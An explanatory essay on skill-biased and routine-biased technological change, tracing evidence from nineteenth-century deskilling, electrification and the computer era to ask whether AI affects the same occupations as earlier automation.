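# Skill-biased technological change and AI: does AI fall on the same occupations as earlier automation?

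## What is skill-biased technological change, and what would it mean for AI to resemble it?

Skill-biased technological change is technical change that raises demand for more skilled workers relative to less skilled workers at given wages. Economists used the idea to explain changes in American pay. Violante's *Skill-Biased Technical Change* reports that between 1965 and 1995 the supply of college-educated labour roughly tripled relative to other labour, while the college wage rose from 1.45 to 1.7 times the high-school wage. Such an increase in supply would normally lower the relative wage, so employers' demand for college-educated workers must have risen a great deal. Economists suspected that computers, which spread through workplaces in those decades, were the cause.

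This led to a general picture in which machines replace people in manual and repetitive jobs and make educated people more valuable. Many accounts of AI describe the opposite. *AI and Employment*, a policy brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, lists managers and business, engineering and legal professionals among the occupations most exposed to AI. It contrasts this with earlier automation, which tended to take over routine tasks from lower-skilled workers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in March 2026 that workers in the most exposed professions tend to be better educated and better paid. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) compared the exposure scores that different research teams had given to occupations and found that the scores converge on high-wage jobs.

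Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, matched the text of patents to descriptions of what each US occupation did, decade by decade from 1850. They found that twentieth-century technology consistently moved demand towards occupations with more education and higher pay. In their calibrated model, AI partly reverses this pattern, moving relative demand towards occupations with less education and lower pay.

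### The supply and demand for skill

The standard model behind the phrase has two kinds of worker, graduates and everyone else. Let H be the amount of graduate labour in the economy and L the amount of other labour, and let AH and AL be numbers that measure how productive technology makes each kind. Output is

Y = [(AH·H)^((σ−1)/σ) + (AL·L)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

The parameter σ is the elasticity of substitution: if graduates become 1% more expensive relative to other workers, employers cut the ratio of graduates to others by σ per cent. Now suppose that competition forces employers to pay each kind of worker the value of what one more hour adds to output. Dividing the graduate wage wH by the other wage wL and taking logarithms gives

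ln(wH/wL) = ((σ−1)/σ)·ln(AH/AL) − (1/σ)·ln(H/L).

The left side is the logarithm of the skill premium, the ratio of skilled to unskilled wages. The H/L term represents supply, and more graduates mean a lower premium. The AH/AL term represents demand, and a rise in AH/AL is skill-biased technological change as long as σ is greater than 1. If σ were below 1, a technology that made graduates more productive would lower their relative pay, because employers would need fewer of them to go with a given amount of other labour.

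If σ = 1.4 and the relative supply of graduates rises by 10% while technology does not change, the premium falls by about 7% (10% divided by 1.4). A graduate who earned 1.70 times the high-school wage would now earn about 1.59 times that wage. AH/AL would have to rise enough to offset this fall for the premium to stay the same.

The value 1.4 comes from Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, who fitted the equation to 25 years of US survey data. They could not observe AH/AL, so they let demand grow along a straight line, and estimated

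ln(wH/wL) = −0.709·ln(H/L) + 0.033·(years) + constant.

Since 0.709 is 1/σ, σ is 1.41. The relative supply of graduates grew by about 4.5% a year over the period, which on its own would have lowered the premium by some 3.2% a year. The demand trend raised it by 3.3% a year. These effects nearly cancel, and the premium had almost no trend over the whole period. But it rose while supply grew slowly until 1971, fell while supply grew fast until about 1979, and rose sharply when supply growth slowed again. The model fitted these swings rather well, and its fit was poor only around the turn of the 1980s.

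Katz and Murphy themselves distrusted an elasticity recovered from 25 observations that are not independent of one another, and later work has given more reason to. Havranek, Irsova and colleagues (2024), in *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution*, pooled the published estimates and corrected for the tendency of some results to reach print more easily than others. They arrived at a mean elasticity of 4, with a lower bound of 2. The difference is not a technicality, as a calculation from Violante's figures for 1965 to 1995 makes plain:

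| Elasticity σ | Fall in the premium if relative supply rises 10% | Premium in 1995 had demand not shifted | Yearly growth in AH/AL needed to reach the actual 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 7% | 0.66 | 12% |
| 2 | 5% | 0.84 | 5% |
| 4 | 2% | 1.10 | 2% |

At every value of σ in the table, the premium would have fallen without a shift in demand, so the evidence still supports a shift towards graduates. How fast demand shifted is much less certain. With σ at 1.4, graduates' relative productivity must have risen about 27-fold in thirty years, which is hard to believe; with σ at 4, it must have risen by less than 80%. In *Wages, Skills, and Skill-Biased Technical Change*, Bowlus, Lochner and colleagues (2023) list other problems, including estimates of σ with the wrong sign and a failure to explain why the premium moved differently for young and old workers. They find that better measures of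 skill help explain that difference.

A shift in demand also doesn't have to come from technology. Trade deficits, weaker unions and a lower real minimum wage were all rival explanations for the wage changes of the 1980s. Katz and Murphy found that trade had little effect until the deficits of that decade, and that changes in the mix of industries and occupations could account for only about a third of the demand shift needed to explain wages. The rest happened within industries and occupations, where one would expect new technology to have its effect, but technology's role is inferred from what was left unexplained.

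### Tasks, routine work and exposure

AH/AL is calculated as whatever value balances the equation given wages and labor supplies, without any direct measure of technology, which is why Violante calls it a "black box". An accounting program that replaces bookkeepers without degrees and a database that makes lawyers faster would both appear as a rise in AH/AL, and nobody could tell from the number which had happened.

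There are several explanations for why new technology might favour skilled workers, and they have different implications. In one that Violante describes, equipment works better alongside skilled labour than unskilled labour, so cheaper equipment permanently raises the wage premium for skill. In another, educated people learn anything new faster, so the premium rises only while a technology is spreading and falls back as everyone else catches up. If this is right, graduates might gain from AI for some years for reasons that have little to do with which jobs AI can do. But both explanations sort people by schooling, and saying which occupations a technology affects also requires describing the work people in them do.

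Economists had noticed that industries that adopted computers also employed more graduates, and they called this skill bias. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) argued that this name only labels the correlation, and proposed breaking work into tasks instead. A task is a unit of work that produces output, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks. A bank teller, for example, counts cash, checks signatures and chats with customers. A cash machine does only the counting, but it has still displaced tellers from a good part of their work.

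"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (2003) calls a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit, written rules. Watching the temperature of a steel finishing line is a routine manual task, and much of bookkeeping is routine cognitive work. A task is non-routine if nobody can state its rules well enough to program them. The paper quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi on this: "We can know more than we can tell". Routine does not mean easy or badly paid. Keeping a ledger is routine even though it takes training, and driving through city traffic was non-routine in 2003 even though most adults could do it.

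The definition of "routine" depends on written rules, which complicates any comparison with AI. Autor and colleagues gave two examples of tasks that could not be programmed: driving in traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal cheque. Machines now do both, because engineers train them on examples instead of writing out the rules. A footnote in the 2003 paper mentions neural networks, but as a technology under development that had played little part in the computer revolution. "Routine" therefore describes quite well what conventional computers could take over, but it is a poor guide to what AI can.

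A task-based model can also represent job polarisation, in which employment in low-wage and high-wage work grows relative to the middle. Many routine tasks are in middle-wage jobs, in offices and on production lines, so technical change that replaces them, which economists call routine-biased, can produce polarisation. The two-group model cannot capture this pattern because it has only a single premium between graduates and everyone else. Whether the computer era is better described as skill-biased or routine-biased is an empirical question.

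An occupation is a bundle of tasks, and its exposure to a technology is the degree to which the technology is able, or designed, to do them. Researchers measure exposure in different ways. Liu and colleagues, for instance, count a task as exposed when its description is close in meaning to the patents of the time. Exposure does not show whether workers gain or lose. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues stress that the common measures capture whether automating a task is feasible and ignore the costs, laws and habits that determine whether anyone does it. OpenAI acknowledges in *The AI jobs transition framework* that exposure alone cannot show which jobs AI will automate, redesign or expand. It then uses further questions to sort 147.9 million US jobs, and puts 18% at high risk of automation, 24% in line for reorganisation, 12% in a group that grows with AI, and 46% in a group with less immediate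 change.

### Incidence, direction and outcome

AI can resemble earlier technology in its incidence, direction, and outcome, which can vary separately. Incidence is which occupations are exposed to the technology. Direction is whether the technology substitutes for the exposed workers or complements them. In del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' examples, self-checkout machines replace cashiers, whereas an autopilot makes a pilot more valuable. Outcome is what then happens to employment and wages.

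Two technologies can affect the same occupation but change demand for it in opposite directions, as clerical work shows. An adding machine and an accounting program both do a clerk's sums, so clerks are exposed to both. Yet Autor and colleagues point out that the advanced machinery of earlier generations sharply raised demand for routine information processing by people, and that clerking grew rapidly in the nineteenth century. Computers, by contrast, took over the calculating and coordinating that bookkeepers and telephone operators did. No one could have predicted from exposure alone whether a new machine would raise or lower demand for clerks.

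The direction in which technology shifts demand does not by itself determine relative wages, and the college premium is the clearest example. On the reading that Katz and Murphy favour, demand shifted towards graduates at a steady pace from the 1960s to the 1980s. Among workers with one to five years' experience, the college wage was 1.61 times the high-school wage in 1969, 1.44 times in 1979 and 1.82 times in 1987. If demand shifted at the same rate throughout, the premium fell and then rose because the number of graduates entering the market changed. A future drop in graduate pay would therefore be weak evidence about AI unless changes in the supply of graduates were taken into account.

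The OECD brief describes AI largely by the occupations exposed to it, and earlier automation by the tasks it took from people. The first description mostly covers which workers are affected, while the second also covers whether the technology helped or displaced them. So AI could mainly affect professionals and still be skill-biased in the textbook sense, if it made them more productive and employers wanted more of them.

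The forecast from Liu and colleagues is more careful because it states the assumption it depends on, which is that AI will automate certain cognitive tasks needing little prior experience, much as mechanisation replaced manual effort. In their account, AI affects different tasks from twentieth-century machinery but also reduces demand for the workers who do them, so it has the reverse effect on who is in demand. Their historical findings give some reason to doubt that AI will reduce demand in this way. Exposure of manual tasks to technology was associated with falling employment throughout, but exposure of cognitive tasks was associated with rising employment before the computer age and with falling employment only after the 1960s. If AI affects professional work as technology did before that change, the same exposure scores would point to more demand for educated workers.

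## Whose work did machines take over before the computer?

During the nineteenth century, American manufacturing moved from artisans' shops to factories. An artisan usually served an apprenticeship and then made products more or less from start to finish. A factory worker did a small part of the job, often at a machine, and could learn it quickly. Labour historians call this replacement of craft workers by less skilled operatives deskilling. The Marxist writer Harry Braverman argued in 1974 that it also lowered craftsmen's relative pay. If he was right, nineteenth-century mechanisation shifted demand away from skilled labour, the reverse of what economists found for the late twentieth century.

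### Hand and machine labour

The best evidence on deskilling comes from *Hand and Machine Labor*, a US government report of 1899. Congress had asked the Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, to compare hand and machine production while people who remembered the old methods were still alive. Wright's agents covered 672 narrowly specified products, 626 of them manufactured goods. For each product they found a factory with modern machinery and a producer who worked by hand, or had once done so. They listed every operation in order, with the worker's job title, the time it took, the tools and the source of power, and matched the hand operations to those in the factory. The report ran to almost 1,600 pages, and Wright thought its results could not be aggregated.

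Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019) digitized the whole study in *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century: The Hand and Machine Labor Study*. In one entry, making 100 pairs of men's medium-grade lace-up shoes took 72 tasks by hand and 173 in a factory, 80 of which used steam power. The shoemaker spent 54 minutes a pair carving a wooden last, the form on which a shoe takes shape, for each customer, while the factory bought standard lasts from a supplier. The factory also had tasks that no shoemaker had done, such as firing the steam engine.

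Across the manufactured products, two-thirds of hand tasks had a single counterpart in the factory and only 4% disappeared. A third of factory tasks were new, and many involved supervising, inspecting or looking after the engines. The new tasks took up 16% of working time in the factory, while the abandoned tasks had taken up 3% of working time in hand production. Making a product took about a seventh of the labour it had taken by hand. Manufacturing still employed far more people, because output grew more than productivity.

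They were not the same people, though. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2024), in *De-skilling*, sorted 1,703 job titles from the report into white-collar workers, skilled blue-collar workers, semi-skilled operatives and common labourers. They then took 4,398 operations that both the shop and the factory performed, so that the work is the same and only the method differs. Skilled blue-collar workers accounted for 43% of the time in the average operation by hand and 12% in the factory. Operatives went from 51% to 83%. (If longer operations count for more, the skilled share falls by less, from 36% to 16%.)

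The steam engine accounts for rather little of the fall in the skilled share of these operations. Factories used power in 55% of the operations, and they did not single out skilled work. Skilled men had held 44% of the operations that factories went on to mechanise and 42% of those they did not. The skilled share fell to 8% in the mechanised operations and to 18% in the others, where no engine was involved.

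This comparison could mislead, since owners mechanised where they expected it to be profitable. Atack and colleagues therefore gave a team member who knew the history of technology only the verbs describing the operations, and asked which activities could have been mechanised by 1900. The resulting list included cutting and sewing but not overseeing or finishing. They used it to predict which operations were mechanised, and estimated the effect of mechanisation from that predicted part alone. Mechanising an operation made it 10 percentage points more likely that less skilled workers took it over. Deskilling occurred in 36% of operations. Since 55% of operations used power, mechanisation accounts for 5.6 of those 36 points, or about 16% of the deskilling.

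The list of verbs is close to what researchers now call an exposure score, and it is a poor guide to who lost work. Within a given product, an operation on the feasible list was about 31 percentage points more likely to be mechanized. Multiplying the two estimates suggests that feasibility raised the chance of deskilling by only about 3 points, against that average of 36%. Even that estimate may be too high, because overseeing and similar activities require judgement and would probably have stayed with skilled workers whatever the source of power.

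The division of labour mattered much more than mechanisation. The average worker performed 49% of a product's operations under the hand method and 9% in the factory. When Atack and colleagues add this difference to the regression, it accounts for 46% of the deskilling. The larger scale of factory production accounts for another 17%, and mechanisation's share drops to 8%. They don't claim that the 46% and 17% are causal, because they had no equivalent of the verb list for the division of labour or scale. But the finding fits the unpowered operations, where skilled workers lost so much ground without mechanisation.

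The report is hard to generalise from because Wright's agents sought out the most advanced factories and the most old-fashioned shops, and they did not sample products at random. Some of the hand records also rest on memory, and one dates from 1813. Atack and colleagues think the report probably overstates deskilling in manufacturing as a whole. I see no reason why the agents' choices would make machinery look less important than it was, though, since the factories were the best-equipped ones they could find.

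### The growth of white-collar work

Wright's agents recorded production tasks, so clerks and managers hardly appear in the report. *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor* (Katz and Margo, 2014) covers them using population census records. Margo is an author of all these papers, but the data are separate. The paper's estimates for 1850 and 1910 are as follows.

| Share of workers | Manufacturing, 1850 | Manufacturing, 1910 | Whole economy, 1850 | Whole economy, 1910 |
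|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar | 3% | 12% | 7% | 20% |
| Skilled blue-collar | 39% | 23% | 12% | 12% |
| Operatives and labourers (plus service workers in the whole economy) | 58% | 65% | 29% | 38% |
| Farming | – | – | 53% | 31% |

Within manufacturing, the share of middle-skill jobs shrank while the shares of low- and high-skill jobs grew. This looks a good deal like the job polarisation of recent decades, except that the middle-skill workers were craftsmen. In the economy as a whole, craftsmen kept their share of employment, partly because growing cities needed builders. Low-skill work overall fell from 58% to 52% of employment because the share of farm labourers halved. Katz and Margo argue that trends in manufacturing do not necessarily hold for the whole economy, and I think the table supports them.

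Whether the share of middle-skilled workers shrank outside manufacturing depends on which occupations count as middle-skilled. Craftsmen and farm operators together fell from 36% to 29% of workers. If clerks and salespeople are included, the share barely changed, from 37% to 38%.

Employment shares alone can't separate demand from supply, so Katz and Margo also collected wages from the US army's pay records for civilians hired at its forts. In the 1820s a craftsman earned 1.94 times a common labourer's wage and a clerk 1.89 times. In the 1870s the ratio was 1.95 for craftsmen and 2.24 for clerks. Clerks became both more numerous and better paid relative to labourers, so demand for them must have grown faster than supply. Craftsmen's relative pay dipped in between but did not decline over the long run, which counts against Braverman's claim about earnings. However, the wages are those of white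 men with typical skills, and these averages would miss a weaver or shoemaker who had to leave the trade. Katz and Margo could also check the craft and clerical wages against pay outside the army much less thoroughly than they could check labourers' wages.

Growth in the size of firms seems to lie behind both the loss of craft jobs in manufacturing and the gain in office jobs. In a sample of manufacturers from 1880, the unskilled share of the workforce was about 13 percentage points higher at those using steam than at those without power. The difference disappears among establishments with the same number of workers. Steam-powered factories employed a larger share of unskilled workers because they tended to be bigger, and big factories could divide up the work. Unlike artisans' shops, big factories also had payrolls, distant customers and many people to supervise, so they hired managers and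 clerks.

### Electricity, continuous processes and schooling

By the late twentieth century, machinery and skilled workers were complements. Goldin and Katz (1998), in *The Origins of Technology-Skill Complementarity*, trace this to the early twentieth century and attribute it to two changes in how factories worked.

One change was the spread of batch and continuous-process production. Batch methods process liquids and molten materials in bulk, as in chemicals or dairying. In a continuous process, raw material goes in at one end and flour, soap or cigarettes come out at the other. Few workers handle the material in between, and mechanics keep the machinery running. The other was the electric motor. Once each machine could have its own motor, factories could also automate much of the hauling and carrying that labourers had done.

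Their model splits manufacturing into two stages. Skilled workers install machinery and maintain it, and unskilled workers use it to make the product. Let K be raw capital, K* working machinery, Ls skilled labour, Lu unskilled labour and Q output. Then

K* = min(λs·Ls, λk·K)

Q = γ·Lu^α·(K*)^(1−α).

In the first equation, every unit of working machinery needs a fixed amount of capital and a fixed amount of skilled labour. In the second, α is the share of total cost that goes to unskilled workers when a firm produces as cheaply as it can. If the unskilled wage is wu and a unit of working machinery costs r*, the cheapest mix satisfies

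Ls/Lu = (1/λs) · ((1−α)/α) · (wu/r*).

A higher α means fewer skilled workers for each unskilled one. Goldin and Katz assume that α was lowest in the artisan's shop, highest in the factory and somewhere in between in continuous-process plants. Moving from shop to factory therefore lowered the relative demand for skill, and moving from factory to continuous process raised it. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.8 in a factory and 0.5 in a continuous-process plant. Then (1−α)/α is 0.25 in the factory and 1 in the plant, so at the same prices the plant employs four times as many skilled workers per unskilled worker. In this model, the assembly line only raises γ, which increases output without changing the mix of workers.

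Within any one method of production, more capital goes with more skilled labour, but a change of method can favour either skilled or less skilled workers. Car making has changed in both directions. Craftsmen fitted the first cars together by hand, and less skilled workers replaced them on assembly lines such as Ford's in 1913. Much later, robots cut the number of operatives and left more of the work to skilled machine crews.

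Testing this was harder, because nobody had recorded the skills of factory workers plant by plant. Goldin and Katz used the 1940 census, the first national one to ask about schooling. Among men aged 18 to 34 in blue-collar manufacturing jobs, 28% had finished high school. The figure was 53% in aircraft and 43% in oil refining and dairy products, but 14% in sawmills and 11% in cotton. They matched these industries to manufacturing censuses from 1909 to 1929 and found that those with more capital per worker in 1909 had better-educated workers in 1940. Lumber had $1,693 of capital per wage earner, while margarine, a continuous-process industry, had $5,871. A difference of that size was associated with a high-school graduation rate 7 points higher.

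Electricity had a similar relationship with schooling. An industry that bought 18 percentage points more of its power as electricity had a graduation rate among its workers 3.6 points higher, but using more total horsepower was not associated with such a difference. Wages followed the same pattern. Based on the 1929 estimates, margarine's heavier use of purchased electricity would be associated with wages 23% higher than in lumber.

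Goldin and Katz also followed 256 industries from 1909 to 1919. Where capital per unit of output grew by 10% more, the white-collar share of the wage bill rose by about 0.6 percentage points more, so the two were linked well before computers. The relationship was weaker in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, although after controlling for output growth it was slightly stronger in the 1980s than in the 1910s. The regression coefficient measures how closely capital growth and the white-collar share moved together across industries, not how far demand shifted. The white-collar share of wages rose by an average of 0.6 points in the 1910s and 3.7 points in the 1980s.

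The schooling evidence is indirect, as it links machinery in 1909 to the education of workers in 1940, most of whom had not been born in 1909. Firms in the Depression may have dismissed their least educated workers first, which would distort the 1940 figures, but most of the high-education industries still ranked high in 1950 and 1960. Purchased electricity may also just be a sign of a newer factory. Goldin and Katz grant this possibility and say they have no hard evidence on why purchased electricity mattered more than power that firms generated themselves. It is also uncertain when capital began to favour skilled labour. Goldin and Katz found similar relationships in data from 1890, and Atack and colleagues cite work on immigration by Lafortune, Lewis and Tessada in which capital was associated with low-skilled labour before 1890 and with skilled labour afterwards.

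In Goldin and Katz's account, common labourers fairly clearly lost out. Purchased electricity rose from 9% to 53% of manufacturing horsepower between 1909 and 1929, and conveyors, cranes and electric trucks took over the labourers' work. Their share of manufacturing workers fell from 24% in 1910 to 14% in 1940. This is much closer to the familiar picture, in which machines replace manual labour and raise the value of workers who can read a blueprint.

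Gray (2013), in *Taking technology to task*, compiled data on the tasks of each occupation from 1880 to 1940 and related the demand for different skills to how fast manufacturing electrified in each state. Electrification raised demand for clerical, numerical, planning and people skills relative to manual ones. But workers in the middle of the skill distribution lost ground to those at both ends, and the main losers were blue-collar workers whose jobs called for dexterity.

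Goldin and Katz's model has only skilled and unskilled workers, so it cannot produce a shrinking middle. In both accounts, office and planning work gained. The accounts differ on the least skilled workers. Goldin and Katz describe labourers losing their jobs to conveyors, while Gray finds that low-skilled workers did better than dexterous ones. Electrified factories may have shed both their haulers and their hand workers and taken on machine tenders, who could count as low-skilled or semi-skilled depending on the classification. I wouldn't put much weight on either account of the lower half. Gray rated occupations with a government study from 1956, by which time electricity had already changed many of the jobs.

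### Glassblowers and telephone operators

While electric power was replacing labourers in some industries, factory methods were still replacing craftsmen in others. Window glass is a late example. A skilled blower looked after his own equipment and blew the glass into a large cylinder, which less skilled workers then cut and made into panes. American producers made all their window glass by hand in 1900 but only 44% of it by hand in 1914, according to figures Goldin and Katz take from Harry Jerome's 1934 survey of mechanisation.

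In fourteen years, a new factory process took more than half the market from some of the most skilled manual workers in the country. This happened during the period in which Goldin and Katz find that machinery favoured skill in manufacturing generally. Jerome's figures measure glass output rather than employment, however, so they do not show what the glassblowers did next. If total output grew, hand production fell by less than its share did. When blacksmiths faced competition from factory-made ploughs and rakes in the nineteenth century, Atack and colleagues describe some of them turning from making tools to repairing them, while others went out of business.

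There is evidence on the workers themselves for telephone operators. Connecting calls by hand was among the most common jobs for young American women in the early 1900s, and operators once made up over half the workforce of AT&T, the dominant telephone company. Inventors developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but AT&T did not start replacing operators with it until some thirty years later, in the late 1910s, and the whole process took nearly a century (Feigenbaum and Gross 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*).

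Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T brought mechanical switching to over half of the US telephone network, converting different cities at different times. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses this timing to isolate the effect of mechanical switching by comparing young women in cities that had converted with young women in cities that had not yet done so. Comparing cities at the same date also removes the effect of the Depression, to the extent that it hit both groups alike. The comparison requires that the order of conversion be unrelated to young women's other job prospects, but AT&T chose the order and had no reason to make it random.

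Mechanical switching eliminated most telephone operators' jobs, but young women who came of working age afterwards were no less likely to have a job than they would otherwise have been. Together, growth in clerical work (which Feigenbaum and Gross class as middle-skilled), lower-skilled service work and some new kinds of job offset the loss.

The women who were already operators did worse. Women usually changed their surnames on marriage, which makes them hard to find in the next census, so Feigenbaum and Gross used genealogical data to link the records. Ten years later the former operators were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or not working at all. Someone who looked only at the employment rate of young women in a city would have missed these losses. I find this the most useful result in the section for thinking about AI, because it shows that figures for a whole labour market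 can look reassuring even when people in the exposed job lose out.

### Skilled, but not schooled

Technical change has not always favoured skilled workers, and technologies before AI also threatened people whose skills took years to acquire. In the 1820s a craftsman earned slightly more than a clerk, and machines and factories later took work from well-paid, highly trained people in manufacturing.

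Craftsmen had mostly learned their skills on the job, so they are a limited precedent for lawyers or engineers. People whose work depended on schooling did well in nearly every episode covered here. The white-collar share of the workforce rose in every census that Katz and Margo use from 1850 to 1910, and in Liu and colleagues' patent-based estimates, cognitive work exposed to new technology also grew before the computer. Telephone operators come closest to an exception, but clerical jobs made up for much of the lost employment. The factory made apprenticeship less valuable. If AI reduced demand for educated workers, it would do the same to schooling, which nothing before the computer had done on a large scale.

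## Was the computer era biased towards skill or against routine work?

Electrified factories had already favoured workers with schooling, and computers at first seemed to do the same. American college graduates worked 20% of all hours in 1980 and earned about 1.48 times the hourly pay of high-school graduates. By 1990 they worked 25% of the hours and earned 1.73 times as much. The main argument for skill bias is that graduates' relative pay rose even as their share of hours grew.

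### Did demand for graduates speed up?

Katz and Murphy could account for the rising premium with steady growth in demand for graduates and a slowdown in their supply. Goldin and Katz, in *The Race between Education and Technology*, follow American pay from 1890 to 2005 and also treat the slowdown in supply from about 1980 as a major reason for the surge. Computers might then have continued the earlier growth in demand without speeding it up.

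Autor, Katz and Krueger (1998), in *Computing Inequality*, tested this by going back to 1940. They inferred demand from the relative supply of graduates and the premium:

growth in demand = growth in supply + σ × growth in the premium.

With Katz and Murphy's σ of 1.4, relative demand for college graduates grew by 2.53 + 1.4 × 1.51, or about 4.6% a year, in the 1980s. The table below shows the other decades. Its last column counts someone with some college as half a graduate.

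| Period | Graduates' share of hours | Premium, change per year | Relative demand, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–50 | 6% to 8% | −1.9% | −0.3% |
| 1950–60 | 8% to 11% | +0.8% | 4.1% |
| 1960–70 | 11% to 14% | +0.7% | 3.5% |
| 1970–80 | 14% to 20% | −0.7% | 4.0% |
| 1980–90 | 21% to 26% | +1.5% | 4.6% |
| 1990–96 | 27% to 28% | +0.4% | 2.1% to 3.0% |

Demand grew by about 2.5% a year from 1940 to 1970 and by 3.8% to 4.0% from 1970 to 1996. Almost all of this apparent acceleration comes from including the 1940s, as Autor, Katz and Krueger acknowledge. The average from 1950 to 1970 is also 3.8%. Goldin and Katz single out the 1940s as a decade in which institutions, as opposed to supply and demand, had a large effect on pay. If they are right, the fall in demand in the table's first row is probably not real, and it makes the later decades look more unusual than they were.

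The evidence from individual industries is better. Within detailed industries, the shift towards graduates sped up between the 1960s and the 1970s and stayed fast, and it sped up most in industries that used computers more heavily. *How Has Computer Use Changed the Labor Market?*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, estimates that computers may explain 30% to 50% of the extra growth in demand for skilled workers since 1970. That is a share of the acceleration, which is much smaller than the whole shift in demand. Autor, Katz and Krueger doubt whether the link is causal, since an industry that was reorganising around graduates anyway might have bought more computers.

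### Timing and pencils

Card and DiNardo (2002), in *Skill-Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality*, argued that the timing did not fit the skill-bias explanation. Overall wage inequality rose steeply in the early 1980s and then levelled off, while computers kept spreading. A quarter of American workers used a computer keyboard at work in 1984, more than a third in 1989 and nearly half in 1993. Card and DiNardo attributed much of the early rise to inflation eroding the minimum wage during the 1980s. They added that skill bias did not explain why the pay gap between men and women narrowed, or why the college premium rose much more for young workers than for older ones.

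The slow growth in demand after 1990 in the table fits their objection. The usual reply is that overall inequality combines two different trends. In the 1990s high earners kept pulling away from the middle, while low earners stopped falling behind it. Between 1960 and 2000, earnings at the 90th percentile rose from 1.81 to 2.27 times the median, while the median rose only from 2.75 to 2.86 times the 10th percentile. This reply still treats technology as a cause of inequality but gives up the simplest version of skill bias, because a technology that rewarded skill at every level should also have widened the gap between middle and low earners.

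The other objection was that computer users earned oddly high wages for having such a common skill. Krueger had estimated in 1993 that Americans who used a computer at work earned 10% to 15% more than otherwise similar workers. *Computers and the Wage Structure*, a working paper from the Levy Economics Institute, points out that this premium was more than twice the return to a year of education, and that it held up while the share of workers using computers nearly doubled.

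DiNardo and Pischke (1997), in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, questioned whether computers caused the higher wages of workers who used them. In a German survey, workers who used pencils, telephones or calculators, or who worked sitting down, also earned more than similar workers who did not. Pencils are unlikely to have transformed the wage structure, so the premium for computers might also reflect the kind of person who gets a desk job.

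Spitz-Oener (2007), in *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited*, repeated the analysis on the 1998/99 wave of the survey. Pencil users no longer earned a premium, telephone users earned slightly less than others, and computer users still earned about 15% more after controlling for use of the other tools. Since 1979, computer users had moved towards analytical and interactive tasks, while pencil users had not. The published version (2008) puts the computer premium at 8% to 15%.

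This defence of the computer premium is only partly convincing. Workers who sat down on the job still earned more in 1998/99, and surely sitting itself did not raise their pay. Controlling for workers' personal characteristics cut the raw computer premium of about 31% by more than 30%, and controlling for their tasks cut the remainder by another 30%, so unmeasured differences could account for some of what was left. But the pencil result does less to undermine the idea that computers changed the demand for labour. If a computer made every engineer in a firm more productive, including those who never used it, engineers' pay would rise, but a comparison of users with non-users would miss the effect.

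### From computers to tasks

Autor, Levy and Murnane asked what computers actually do at work. In their model, a firm produces output Q from routine tasks, which people (LR) or computers (C) can do, and non-routine tasks, which only people (LN) can do:

Q = (LR + C)^(1−β) · LN^β

Here β is the share of income that goes to non-routine work. People and computers are perfect substitutes in routine tasks, so the routine wage cannot exceed the price of computing. When that price falls, firms use more routine input, which makes each hour of non-routine work more valuable. The ratio of non-routine to routine pay rises by 1/β per cent for each 1% fall in the price. If β is 0.5 and the price of computing halves, the routine wage halves and the non-routine wage doubles. Some workers then switch to non-routine work, and computers supply all the additional routine input.

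The numbers are not meant literally, since the price of computing has fallen more than a trillion-fold and clerical wages have not fallen nearly that much. The argument requires only that computers replace people more easily in routine tasks than in non-routine ones.

To test this, Autor, Levy and Murnane classified work as routine or non-routine and as cognitive or manual, then split non-routine cognitive work into two types. They took a score for each type from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* (DOT), a US government handbook for which examiners visited workplaces and rated more than 12,000 occupations. They converted the scores into ranks, so that the average worker in 1960 stood at 50 on each.

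| Type of task | Examples | DOT score | Predicted effect of computers | Change in average rank, 1970–98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | Medical diagnosis, testing hypotheses | Mathematics required | Complement | +6.8 |
| Non-routine interactive | Managing, persuading | Direction, control and planning | Complement | +11.5 |
| Routine cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation | Working to set limits, tolerances or standards | Replace | −8.7 |
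| Routine manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly | Finger dexterity | Replace | −4.3 |
| Non-routine manual | Cleaning buildings, driving trucks | Coordination of eye, hand and foot | Little either way | −4.9 |

These changes come only from people moving between occupations, because each occupation's scores are held at their 1977 values. Both routine measures rose in the 1960s, so their later fall fits the arrival of computers.

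The DOT scores are rough proxies. Finger dexterity, for example, is a poor guide to whether a machine could do a job by following written rules, since surgeons need it as well as watch assemblers. When Autor, Levy and Murnane replaced each score with a blend of several related ones, the results weakened. The fall in routine cognitive work was significantly related to computers only in the 1990s, and interactive work was already significantly related to them in the 1960s, before computers could have caused the relationship.

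The regressions start from the prediction that industries with more routine work would adopt more computers. In industries where the routine share of work was 10 percentage points higher in 1960, the share of workers using computers in 1997 was about 13 percentage points higher. But the routine share explains only a tenth of the variation in computer use between industries.

Next they related changes in tasks to the spread of computers across 140 industries, separately for each decade. In the 1990s, routine cognitive work fell by about 1.8 ranks more in industries where computer use grew by 10 percentage points more per decade. The link was weaker in the 1980s and 1970s, and in the 1960s it was small enough to be chance. If the industries that adopted computers had always been moving away from routine work, the link would have appeared in the 1960s too.

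The shift away from routine work in computerising industries was strongest among workers who had only finished high school, so it was not simply a result of those industries hiring more graduates, who do less routine work in any industry. The shift also happened within occupations. Comparing the 1977 and 1991 editions of the DOT, Autor, Levy and Murnane found that routine cognitive work fell most in the occupations where computer use grew most. For example, a government careers guide listed typing, shorthand and dealing with callers as secretaries' tasks in 1976, and training new staff and doing research on the internet in 2000. Routine manual work did not show this pattern within occupations.

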